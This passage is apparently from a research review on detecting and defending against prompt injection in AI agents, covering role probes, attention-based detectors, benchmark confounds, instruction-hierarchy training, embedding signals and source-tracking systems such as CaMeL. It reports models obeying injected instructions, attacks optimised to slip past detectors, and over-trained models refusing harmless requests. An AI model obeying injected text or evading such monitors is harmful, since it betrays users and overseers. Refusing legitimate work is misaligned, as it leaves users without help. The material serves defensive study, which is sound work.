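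A larger test used 2,156 clean runs and conversations and several thousand attacks on each model, from AgentDojo and the researchers' own tasks. They kept only attacks that had succeeded at least once in eight attempts, because an attack that never succeeds doesn't need to be detected. On both models, the probes caught more than 99% of the attacks without flagging any of the clean runs or conversations.

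Probes built by Ye and colleagues' recipe caught fewer attacks than the new probes at these low false-alarm rates, even though Edelman and colleagues trained more than 100 versions for each model and kept whichever did best on the test itself. Probes trained directly to separate injected tool results from clean ones also did worse than the new probes.

Edelman and colleagues credit the improvement to training on whole conversations. Ye and colleagues' recipe puts a web passage inside a single tagged message, so a probe can succeed by detecting that a tool tag has appeared earlier. In a conversation, user and tool tags have both appeared, so the probe has to identify which one currently applies. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the new probes were also trained on about 350 times as many documents and on random tokens instead of web text. Edelman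 and colleagues found that random tokens were the most effective training content, perhaps because they leave the probe nothing to learn from except the tags.

### Whether the true role is still readable

The alarm works because the probe gets the role wrong. It attributes tool text to another speaker, and only the harness's record shows the error. A probe that always identified the true role would always match that record and never trigger the alarm. The result extends Ye and colleagues' finding. Even with every layer available, a probe trained only on real tags responds to imitations as if they were real.

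The model may still represent the true role elsewhere. As in the earlier example with two numbers, the probe's training did not favor a feature that responded only to real tags. Edelman and colleagues prove a similar point about a two-layer network. They construct one rule that treats imitation tags as real and another that ignores them, and show that both give the same results on any conversation without imitations.

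The fine-tuned Qwen model offers some evidence that the true role is recoverable. After training on imitation tags, it correctly identified the sender under formats that were not in its training data, so it must still be able to distinguish the real tags. But fine-tuning changed the model, and the original may never have computed the distinction. A direct test would be to train a probe on the unchanged model to tell real user messages from imitations inside tool results, then try the probe on new kinds of imitation.

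### Detecting an injection and predicting its success

Most detectors look for an injection and ignore how the model represents the speaker. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, trained a linear classifier on the activations of a document's last token to tell whether the document contained an instruction. In their tests, it raised false alarms on 0.5% of clean documents and missed 1.4% of attacks. They acknowledge that it may also flag documents that contain legitimate instructions, such as the landlord's notice of a rent increase that the user told the agent to follow.

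Hung and colleagues took a different approach in *Attention Tracker* (2024). A model computes attention in many separate units called heads, and in some heads an injection draws attention away from the user's instruction. For each of these heads, the method calculates

focus = attention to the instruction / (attention to the instruction + attention to the data)

If a head gives a weight of 0.3 to the instruction and 0.1 to the web page, its focus is 0.75. The detector averages the focus over the chosen heads and treats a low average as a sign of attack. Hung and colleagues chose heads whose scores on normal text and on simple attacks were far apart.

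Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, compared both methods with Dong and colleagues' exposure probe, a version of the role probe, and J-Lens. Anthropic developed J-Lens to translate activations into words the model might be about to use. Gupta and Tembey used it to look for words such as "injection" and "fraud". They tested each model, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs. The table gives separate AUROCs for attacks that the model followed and attacks that it did not.

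| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe (Systemness) | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield and J-Lens did better on failed attacks, and the other three did better on successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy to detect and easy for the model to reject, while a subtler one may influence the model without looking much like an attack. This fits the gap that Dong and colleagues found between recognising a risk and acting on it.

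The role probe's scores do not test Edelman and colleagues' alarm. Gupta and Tembey put the task and the outside content in a single user message, so high Userness would have matched the content's actual role. They measured Systemness instead, averaged over up to 16 tokens of the content. Averaging can dilute the signal from a short command in a long document.

The way the attacks were assembled may also have affected the comparison. Some of the successful attacks were made by taking failed ones, adding text that presented the embedded instruction as authoritative, and keeping the new versions that worked. These made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma (41%), so a detector that responded to the added text would look better on successful attacks. On Qwen they made up only 53 of 800 (7%), and the same three methods still did better on successful attacks, so the added text probably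 doesn't explain the whole pattern.

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained separate probes to detect an injection and to predict whether the model would follow it. Both used the same attention ratio as Attention Tracker. Across six open models and four tasks, the detection probe detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000. Its score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the probe trained on success. A single probe trained to separate successful attacks from everything else reached 0.949, so almost all of the gain came from training on outcomes rather than from using two probes.

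Blocking every injection also blocks the work users asked for. On a task that involved judging sentiment, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks with a baseline instruction template and all 500 with each of the two most protective templates. A detector that flags any injection would have rejected every attack, including those the model resisted. Under the baseline template, BASIS rejected 12.4% of the resisted attacks and let through successful attacks amounting to 1.6% of the total. Letting resisted attacks through is probably riskier for an agent, because the injected text stays in its input and may influence a later step.

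Attention Tracker's good results don't seem to carry over to agents that work through several steps. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) reports that its average AUROC was 0.97 on short single prompts but 0.57 on AgentDojo. Reselecting the attention heads with AgentDojo examples raised it only to 0.62. In one small model, about 42% of heads gave the user's instruction a larger share of attention during an attack, and Attention Tracker discards such heads. A classifier that could use them reached 0.94 on AgentDojo when trained on it, but at most 0.65 when trained on another dataset. The AgentDojo sample had only 51 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain. The security company HiddenLayer sponsored the study.

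### High scores for the wrong reason

A detector can separate attacks from harmless text without having learned what makes something an attack. If all the harmless examples are business emails and all the attacks come from a hacking contest, the detector only needs to recognise emails. Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, measured this effect with 18 datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Probes trained on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when every dataset contributed to both training and testing, but 0.912 when they were tested on a dataset left out of training. Across the four models tested, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

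A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time, using Llama's activations. When Fomin removed the directions that carried this information, the attack probe got slightly worse, apparently because some of those directions also helped it recognise attacks. None of Fomin's seven remedies closed the gap. The results also varied unpredictably between models. On one set of agent attacks that the probes had not trained on, they caught 98.9% using Llama's activations and none using those of a small Qwen model.

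Length and position can mislead a probe even within one dataset. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) inserted attacks into recorded web-browsing sessions. Their probes detected attacks hidden in text with AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier given only the position of the step, the number of steps, the prompt's length and how much longer it was than the clean version scored 1.000. This comparison is artificial, because an attack always lengthened the prompt and a real system would have no clean version to compare it with. But it shows that a perfect score on such data would not be evidence that a probe had recognised an attack.

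The probe did far better on visible banners, with an AUROC of 0.998. The researchers then replaced the malicious wording with meaningless characters, keeping the banner's position, colour and font. The probe still separated these banners from clean screenshots (0.998), but it could not tell malicious banners from meaningless ones (0.489). It separated malicious banners from ordinary instructions somewhat better (0.718), so it may have learned something about meaning. All these results come from 20 test sessions.

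Text position also confounds role probes. Ye and colleagues found that Systemness in gpt-oss-20b falls as text gets further from the start of the string, whatever its tag. If the same is true of Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, shorter or earlier passages would tend to score higher in Gupta and Tembey's comparison. Edelman and colleagues avoid the worst of these problems by training their probe without attacks, so it cannot learn features peculiar to one collection of attacks. The probe may still confuse quotation with impersonation. A saved chat log or an email full of requests contains genuine user-like text, and Ye and colleagues found that real user messages keep high Userness under a tool tag, so such a file could cause a false alarm.

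### How many alarms are real

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one tool result in 1,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 80% of injections and flags 1% of clean results. Out of 100,000 results, 100 contain injections and the detector catches 80 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean results. Only 80 of the 1,079 alarms are real, or about 7%. In general, if p is the share of results with an injection, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

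share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

AUROC doesn't depend on p, so it cannot show whether an alarm would be useful. In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08% before half the alarms were real. False alarms also accumulate during long tasks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an agent that reads 50 clean results has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

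Edelman and colleagues' results look much better by this measure, but their sample is too small to show that most alarms would be real. Zero false alarms in 2,156 clean cases is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.14% (the 95% confidence limit). At that rate, with 99% detection and one injection per 1,000 results, about 41% of alarms would be real. This might be good enough if the harness asks the user to confirm the next action, but probably not if it ends the task. The estimate also assumes that the clean cases resemble what the agent reads, including chat logs and emails.

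### Attackers who know about the probe

An attacker who knows that a probe is in use can look for text that fools the model without raising the probe's score. Zou and colleagues tested PIShield against attacks optimised for both aims by an attacker with full access to the model and the classifier. PIShield missed at most 2% of them. They suggest that the aims conflict, because whatever makes the model follow an instruction also makes the instruction easier to detect. Their test allowed 100 rounds of optimisation per attack, and a determined attacker could run many more.

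The conflict was weaker in BASIS. Qin and colleagues optimised 50 attacks against the probe that predicts success. The model followed 45 of them, and 12 of those also got past the defence, so 24% succeeded, compared with 0.6% of ordinary attacks. Three other sets of optimised attacks failed to get through. Fomin's tests did not include attackers who adapt to the probe, and Gupta and Tembey did not let attackers see the detectors' scores.

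Edelman and colleagues tested their probe against injections that told the model to misreport the speaker, but they report no attacks optimised against the probe. In principle, a mismatch alarm should be hard to evade. If an attack works only by making the model represent the page's words as the user's, lowering the probe's score should also make the attack fail. This holds only if the probe reads the representation that guides the model's behaviour. In the earlier steering experiments, changing the user-role direction affected attacks on gpt-oss-20b but not on Qwen3-30B. If a probe reads a direction like the one in Qwen, an attacker may be able to lower its score without weakening the attack.

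## Making the true source decide

An alarm can stop an agent that has mistaken a web page for its user, but the model will make the same mistake next time. It would be better for a text's real source to determine its authority, however the text sounds. The harness already has that information. Developers can train the model to rely on the role tags, give it a signal that is harder to overlook than a tag, or have ordinary software track sources and block actions that the wrong source has caused.

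### Training the order of authority

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced instruction-hierarchy training in 2024. *StruQ* (2024), another defence, uses a common method. It starts with ordinary training examples, each with an instruction, some data and a good response. It then inserts an instruction from another example into the data and trains the model to respond only to the original instruction.

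A model can do well on such examples without learning much about roles. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data similar to Wallace and colleagues'. In their test, the system message told the model to refuse certain requests, and an added sentence told it to disregard that rule. When the added sentence was in the user's message, the tuned model correctly refused 99.8% of the time. But it also refused 99.2% of the time when the sentence was in the system message, which had the authority to lift the rule. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 100% and 74%, respectively. Training had made the model less sensitive to roles, apparently because it had learned to ignore that kind of sentence whoever wrote it.

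To find out what models use in place of roles, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples. In each, the system message set a task, and the user's message could be read either as data for that task or as a separate instruction. For instance, the system might ask whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user might write "What if humans could live forever?" The right reply is "Hypothetical". The researchers then tested the model on attacks against a password checker. Because the training examples contained no attacks, the model could not succeed by recognising ones it had already seen.

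The model resisted 86% and 90% of the attacks in two collections, but only 33% in two others. It often failed when the user asked for something like a grammar check, which resembled the tasks that system messages had set during training. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's answers hardly changed, because it had been identifying the instruction by the type of task. Adding swapped examples to the training raised resistance in the second pair of collections to 96% and 72%.

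The retrained model had a different weakness. It began to obey the user's attack if a few harmless general sentences came before the key instruction in the system message. In one test its accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% after the first insertions. Inserting blank filler also weakened its resistance, as did changing only the position numbers that tell the model where each token is. The model was treating whatever came closest to the start of the string as authoritative. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that Systemness in gpt-oss-20b falls at later positions.

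### A gap in the numbering

Wang and colleagues expected that patching one shortcut would only expose the next, so they tried to make the real boundary between roles easier to learn. If the last system token has position k, the first user token normally has position k + 1. They changed this to k + 1 + d, with d set to 256 or 512, and numbered the tokens consecutively within each message. With d = 512, a user message that follows an eight-token system message starts at position 520 instead of 8.

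The table shows the share of attacks that Llama resisted after training on the original examples, without the swapped ones.

| Training method | Gandalf Summarization | Gandalf Ignore | TensorTrust extraction | TensorTrust hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90% | 86% | 33% | 33% |
| Training the tag tokens too | 93% | 89% | 35% | 32% |
| Position gap | 85% | 94% | 62% | 37% |

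The gap helped in three of the four collections and barely affected performance on ordinary inputs, but the swapped examples helped far more in both TensorTrust collections. Combining the two worked better than using the swapped examples alone. Training the tag tokens achieved little.

The attacks came from fixed collections, and the researchers examined the models' outputs and next-word scores, not how the models represented roles. The method may also be hard to extend to agents, because one gap can separate a single system message from a single user message, but user and tool text may alternate dozens of times in an agent's session.

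### Why tag and style must disagree in training

In ordinary conversations, style identifies the speaker almost as well as the tags do, so a model has little reason to learn to use the tags. Its training therefore has to include text whose tag and style disagree, and these disagreements have to vary. If text that sounds like an attack appears only under low-ranking tags, and the right response is always to ignore it, the model can learn to ignore such text everywhere. That is probably what happened to GPT-3.5. A better set of examples puts the same words under both high-ranking and low-ranking tags, with a different right response for each. A rule based only on the words then gets half of these examples wrong.

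*StruQ* partly does this, because its inserted instructions come from the training set and can be genuine instructions in other examples. Wang and colleagues' swapped examples go further. But training examples can only stop a model from relying on cues that conflict with the tag in those examples. Edelman and colleagues' model, for example, learned to ignore misleading content, but imitation tags still fooled it.

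### OpenAI's training in 2026

In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. Each task put a simple rule, such as a word the reply must include, in a high-ranking message, and a short program checked whether the reply obeyed. A second model wrote a lower-ranking message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. It tested its drafts on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them, so the attacks became harder to resist as training went on.

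Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness rose from 44% to 100% on an internal set of fixed injections against agents, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark.

The researchers also hired 127 people to attack the models, paid bounties for successful attacks, and let them revise their attempts. The table shows the results. For the last row, a second copy of the trained model checked each reply for violations.

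| Model | Attempts per assignment | Assignments in which the attack succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

This is a real gain against people who adapt their attacks, especially since they tried harder against the trained model. However, their assignments came from the same families of tasks as the training, so the result is weaker evidence about web pages and email. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished version of GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate kept climbing. They reported no test of GPT-5-Mini's activations, so it may have learned to use the tags, to recognise more kinds of attack, or both.

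A model can also learn the order of authority in training and still not apply it every time. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) told Gemma 4 in the system message to answer only in English, then asked for French at the end of the conversation. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one harmless exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. Yet when they asked it only whether the request conflicted with an earlier rule, it was almost always right. As with the eyewitnesses, a direct question brought out information that the model was otherwise not using.

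They turned this into a defence in which the model checks its draft reply against the higher-ranking instructions and rewrites it if necessary. Their monitors reduced GPT-5.3's violations by up to 86% under fixed attacks, but by only 45% under adaptive attacks. The reasoning also showed that some failures had nothing to do with identifying the speaker. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on safety tasks, it had mostly worked out the right priority and then broken the rule in its reply.

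### The cost of learned suspicion

Ye and colleagues argue that teaching a model to recognise attacks has a drawback even when it works. If a model learns that text in the style of its own reasoning may be forged, but cannot tell which reasoning is really its own, it has to treat all of it as suspect. Attackers can then search for forgeries that fall just short of looking suspicious, while the model has to check reasoning it should be able to use directly.

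The same applies to users. A model that refuses to upload a file of passwords because attackers often request this will also refuse the file's owner. Ye and colleagues point out that this moves control away from the user. The model then applies its own standard for which requests are acceptable, regardless of who made them.

OpenAI's experiment gives some support to the part about users. One group of training tasks was made up of harmless requests reworded to look forbidden, and the model lost its reward if it refused them. The next table shows average scores with and without those tasks.

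| Training tasks | Robustness | Avoiding needless refusals | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| Without the reworded requests | 95.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% | 61.3% |

Without the reworded requests, the model became slightly more robust and much less helpful, as we would expect from a stricter criterion. But the results also show that developers can avoid much of this loss of helpfulness by training on innocent requests that resemble attacks. The remaining loss was modest. The fully trained model's win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model was 66%, compared with 71% for the original GPT-5-Mini, and its score for users' preferences was 40%, compared with 46%.

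The harm done by suspicion should also depend on how often users say the same things as attackers. Few people ask an assistant to send their passwords to an unfamiliar server, so being suspicious of that request does little harm, but being suspicious of every request to forward an email would be a serious nuisance. With reasoning, the overlap is nearly complete because a good forgery looks just like the real thing. Ye and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest there, though nobody seems to have measured that case.

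Training against injections can damage a model in less obvious ways. SecAlign trains a model to prefer answering the user's instruction over an injected one. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B with and without SecAlign on school maths problems, using prompts that contained no untrusted text. Without worked examples, the SecAlign version solved 92.2% of the problems, about as many as the original. With one worked example in the prompt, the original solved 93.7% and the SecAlign version 2.0%. Shilov and colleagues blame the drop on training data that covered only single, simple exchanges. A worked example puts a second question in the prompt, and a model trained to answer only one of two requests may well have answered the wrong one.

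### Signals that text cannot carry

A role tag marks the start of a stretch of text, and the model has to carry the role forward, perhaps for thousands of tokens. Several defences instead mark every token.

The simplest method is spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in 2024. In one version, the harness puts a special character between the words of a fetched page, and the system message explains that text marked this way is data. The attacker's words get the mark too, because the harness adds it after fetching the page. But the marks and the explanation are ordinary tokens, so the model may still ignore them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo spotlighting is substantially less secure than CaMeL, a defence that keeps its records outside the model.

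A signal can also bypass the text altogether. Before its first layer, a model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "add" normally gets the same embedding whether it comes from the user or from the library's page. Tong Wu and colleagues proposed segment embeddings in 2024, which add a learned vector for the role:

embedding′ = embedding(token) + s(role)

The harness chooses the role, and nothing written on a web page can change it.

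Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data and leave those of instructions alone. They divide each embedding into pairs of numbers and turn every pair by 90 degrees:

(x, y) → (−y, x)

The dot product of the old and new pairs is x(−y) + yx = 0, so a word's embedding as data starts at right angles to its embedding as an instruction. The rotation keeps the distances and angles among data words, so the model can still learn to read them. By contrast, adding a small vector might hardly change the embedding.

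Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six open models on ordinary instructions with no examples of attacks. The rotation lowered the average success rate of indirect attacks from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. Segment embeddings made almost no difference on average, but they do better when the model is trained against attacks. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) reports that a model with segment embeddings resisted 85.6% of one set of simple indirect attacks, compared with 25.6% for an undefended model. A model trained with a newer method, which uses more varied attacks and explicit reasoning about instructions, resisted 92.4%.

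All of these attacks were fixed. In *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025), Kariyappa and Suh tested an attacker who could see inside the model. They suspected that a signal added only at the start weakens on its way through the layers, so they added it again at every layer:

h′(layer) = h(layer) + s(layer, role)

Adding the signal to an 8-billion-parameter model with three levels of authority takes about 400,000 extra parameters. Over 200 rounds, the attacker used the model's own calculations to adjust 100 tokens placed before the injected instruction. The table gives attack success rates for models that had the same training against injections and differed only in the signal.

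| Model | Special tokens at boundaries | Segment embeddings | Signal at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

All three signals kept the success rate of fixed attacks at or below 0.5%, so those tests could not show which signal was best. The adaptive attack tried only to make the model print one word, in single exchanges without tools.

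### Controlling attention

Instead of telling the model where each token came from and hoping that it takes notice, Shilov and colleagues limit how far some parts of the model can attend to untrusted text. Their method learns a gate for each attention head. If a head would give token j the weight a(j), the gated weight is

a′(j) = g(j) a(j) / Σ g(i) a(i)

where g is between 0 and 1 and depends on whether the tokens are trusted. Suppose a head gives equal weight to the user's request and to an injected one. A gate of 0.1 on untrusted text changes the split from 50:50 to about 91:9. Other heads can keep their gates open, so the model can still read the page.

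They tested this with an attacking model that learned by trial and error to write injections. The table shows the highest success rate any of their trained attackers achieved.

| Target | No defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

On the fixed version of the same benchmark, attacks against gpt-oss-20b never succeeded, even without a defence. The figures for the gates are probably somewhat too low, because the attacker trained against the gated gpt-oss-20b had very few successes to learn from, and the 10% came from an attacker trained against SecAlign.

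Attackers who could see inside the model still succeeded, but they needed roughly three times as much computing power to reach a 50% success rate. We would expect this from a gate that is only partly closed, because with a gate of 0.1, an injection that attracts ten times as much attention as before has the same influence it had without the gate.

*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) describes another design in which the application labels every token's origin. With this design, two attacks optimised against the model succeeded less than a tenth as often. The paper's explanation is that no wording can change a token's label. That is true, but an attack could still succeed if its wording made the model comply despite the label.

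The newer methods also differ in how well the model works afterwards. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, ASIDE models mostly failed to produce usable tool calls and completed only 10% of AgentDojo's tasks. The gated models' performance stayed close to that of the originals.

### Whether the model uses the signal

A model could receive a perfect signal of the source and still identify the speaker by style, because ordinary training doesn't force it to use a new input when the old cues work. The signal can also be too faint. Kariyappa and Suh found that their added vectors gave poor results in Qwen because its activations were much larger than the vectors. Results improved when they made the vectors' starting values five times larger.

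Zverev and colleagues checked this most thoroughly, by training a probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to separate instructions from data. With ASIDE, the probe was perfect at the start and stayed more accurate than with any other method throughout the model. With segment embeddings, it was also perfect at the start, but in later layers its accuracy fell to about what it was in a model with no special signal. This supports Kariyappa and Suh's suspicion that a signal added at the start can fade.

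A readable signal may still have no effect, so the researchers looked for signs that the model was using it. They found a direction in the activations that responds to instructions. In the ordinary model, 39% of the tokens in injected instructions activated it, compared with 15% with ASIDE. They then gave the injected instructions instruction embeddings instead of data embeddings, without changing the words of the prompts. The attack success rate almost doubled. Since nothing else had changed, the signal must have been affecting the model's behaviour.

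They did not test whether style still decides which speaker the model perceives. Their probe separates instructions from data, but Llama could represent a line as data while also representing it as something the user would say. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to judge defences. One could give the embeddings of data to real user messages, which kept at least 76% Userness under a tool tag, and see whether Userness falls. Shilov and colleagues did apply role-confusion probes to their gated models, along with tests that disabled individual heads. They report that instruction following is spread over many heads and layers, so it cannot be blocked in a single place.

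A more direct proposal is to steer the role representation itself. The harness knows that a token came from a tool, so software could set the token's position along a role direction to the value that is normal for tool text. If d has length 1 and c is that value, then

h′ = h + (c − d · h) d

After this change, d · h′ equals c, whatever the text's style contributed. Adding a fixed amount instead would be less reliable, because text in a very strong style might still end up on the wrong side. The signal that Kariyappa and Suh add at every layer is a kind of fixed steering, except that the model learns the vectors and adapts to them in training.

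Steering needs no retraining, but it works only if the model's behaviour depends on the direction the researchers have found. *CounterSteer*'s results suggest that this is not true of Qwen3-30B. Even where steering works, style could still influence the decision along other directions. Training with the signal in place, as ASIDE does, at least gives the model a chance to rely on it.

There is also an argument that no signal of this kind can ever be fully reliable. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider how well anyone could recover the source of a text from the model's representations. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

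½ (1 − TV)

where TV is again the total variation distance, now between the two kinds of representation. If the distance is 0.98, the best possible judge is wrong 1% of the time. The error is zero only if the representations never overlap. For ordinary embeddings they must overlap, because the same word has the same embedding everywhere. For later layers, Pant and colleagues assume overlap instead of proving it, and ASIDE removes the shared embeddings on which the first part depends. So the argument shows that ordinary models offer no guarantee, but not how often a well-trained one would fail. By their account, a guarantee requires either attention that untrusted text cannot enter at all, or a check outside the model.

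### Records outside the model

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, puts that check in ordinary software. It builds on an idea of Willison's from 2023, to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes how it works. For the library task, it would go roughly like this:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the library's page, extracts the opening hours and creates a calendar entry called "Library hours".
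2. A second model, which cannot use tools, reads the page and returns the hours.
3. The software running the program stores the hours together with a record of where they came from and who may see them.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the records of all the values involved and allows or blocks the call.

The hidden sentence about pancakes reaches only the second model. It may make that model return nonsense instead of the hours, but it cannot change the title of the entry or add a step to the program. This protection does not require either model to identify the speaker correctly.

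The order of the steps is essential. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) sets out the logic of such labels and shows that changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value the software still counts as trusted. It also points out that an ordinary agent couldn't send email under a policy of this kind. Such an agent reads the page before it decides what to send, so everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted and the policy would block every email.

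Labels can also follow information from one agent to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an injection in a database. One agent reads the injected text and passes it to a second agent, which coordinates the work. The second agent's software still treats the text as untrusted, even though it came from another agent.

### Source authorisation

In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) give a general rule for such software to enforce. The rule, source authorisation, requires the instructions behind an action to come from an authenticated source, such as a logged-in user. A separate rule requires each action to serve the user's task. They define an indirect prompt injection as a case that breaks both rules.

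This definition handles delegation better than a simple ranking of roles does. In the example of the landlord's notices, raising the rent payment follows an outside instruction but serves the user's task, so it is not an attack. Changing the account that receives the rent breaks both rules.

Checking the first rule requires knowing where each input came from and which input the agent was following when it acted. The harness can record each input's source, but which input the agent followed is hidden in the model's computations. Siu and colleagues treat the function that would identify that input as an ideal that real defences can only approximate. Researchers have been trying to find the same information with probes and steering. CaMeL avoids the problem because its planning model receives only the user's request, so the program it writes cannot be following anyone else's instructions.

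### What it costs

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 open models, 13 of them small, and compared it with undefended agents and with their own simpler system.

| | Undefended | CaMeL | CapLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, of 13,935 | 2,322 | 20 | 0 |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 59.4% | 24.9% | 28.1% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 50.2% | 27.2% | 29.0% |
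| Tokens per task | 28,000 | 93,700 | 17,100 |

Some of CaMeL's security comes from inaction, since an agent that does nothing is safe from injection. But inaction can't account for most of that security, because under attack CaMeL completed about half as many tasks as the undefended agents and allowed less than 1% as many successful attacks.

Much of the work was lost because models could not write a working program. One model's programs failed 68% of the time. In the Gemma 4 family, the failure rate fell from 22.9% in the smallest model to 3.3% in the largest tested, so the leading models of late 2026 should lose much less work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the drop in completed tasks under CaMeL as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

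In CapLite, before reading any outside text, the model lists the actions it will take. Fixed code, rather than rules written by the model, then allows an action only if its recipients, amounts, accounts and web addresses appear in the user's request. Xu and colleagues also tried two attacks aimed at this design, and none of the 272 attempts succeeded. Adaptive attackers gain nothing by rewording an injection, because the protection does not depend on its wording. But the design is inflexible. If the user asks an agent to pay the amount on a landlord's notice, that amount is not in the request, so CapLite has to stop and ask.

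Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the planner has to write its program without seeing what the screen will show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested CaMeL on 17 tasks. CaMeL raised the number of tokens the models read from 1.8 million to 3.0 million, and the number they wrote from about 13,000 to 456,000. The tasks cost $5.40 in total, or about 32 cents each. Adding checks for fake screen elements, such as spoofed banners, raised the total to as much as $18.37. The defended agents could make up to five attempts at each task, which may explain part of the increase.

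### What source records miss

CaMeL and CapLite restrict an agent's actions much more than its words. Xu and colleagues left 20 test cases out of their attack count because the attacker in those cases wanted only to add a sentence to the agent's final answer, which CapLite does not prevent. CapLite also does not check the body of a message. An injected page could therefore still put a false statement in a report, or in an email to someone the user named.

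A record of sources also doesn't catch false information. If somebody has falsified the library's opening hours, the record correctly traces the false hours to the page the user asked about, so a sensible policy will let them through. A forged notice from the landlord would get the same label as a genuine one.

These systems also assume the user's message is trustworthy. That makes sense when the attacker is a stranger who writes web pages, but it leaves out direct injection. Most of Ye and colleagues' forged reasoning arrived in user messages, and a record of sources would not have flagged it. Such a record would also miss an injection in a document the user pasted into the request. Signals inside the model have an advantage here, because the harness could mark the pasted text as data if the user indicated where it began. Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with systems like CaMeL,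 which would also give the model that reads untrusted text some protection of its own.

All of these defences depend on the harness labelling text correctly. The coding agents that Fei and colleagues studied mislabelled their own summaries as user messages. If such a summary included words from a web page, a model or policy that relied entirely on labels would give those words the user's authority.
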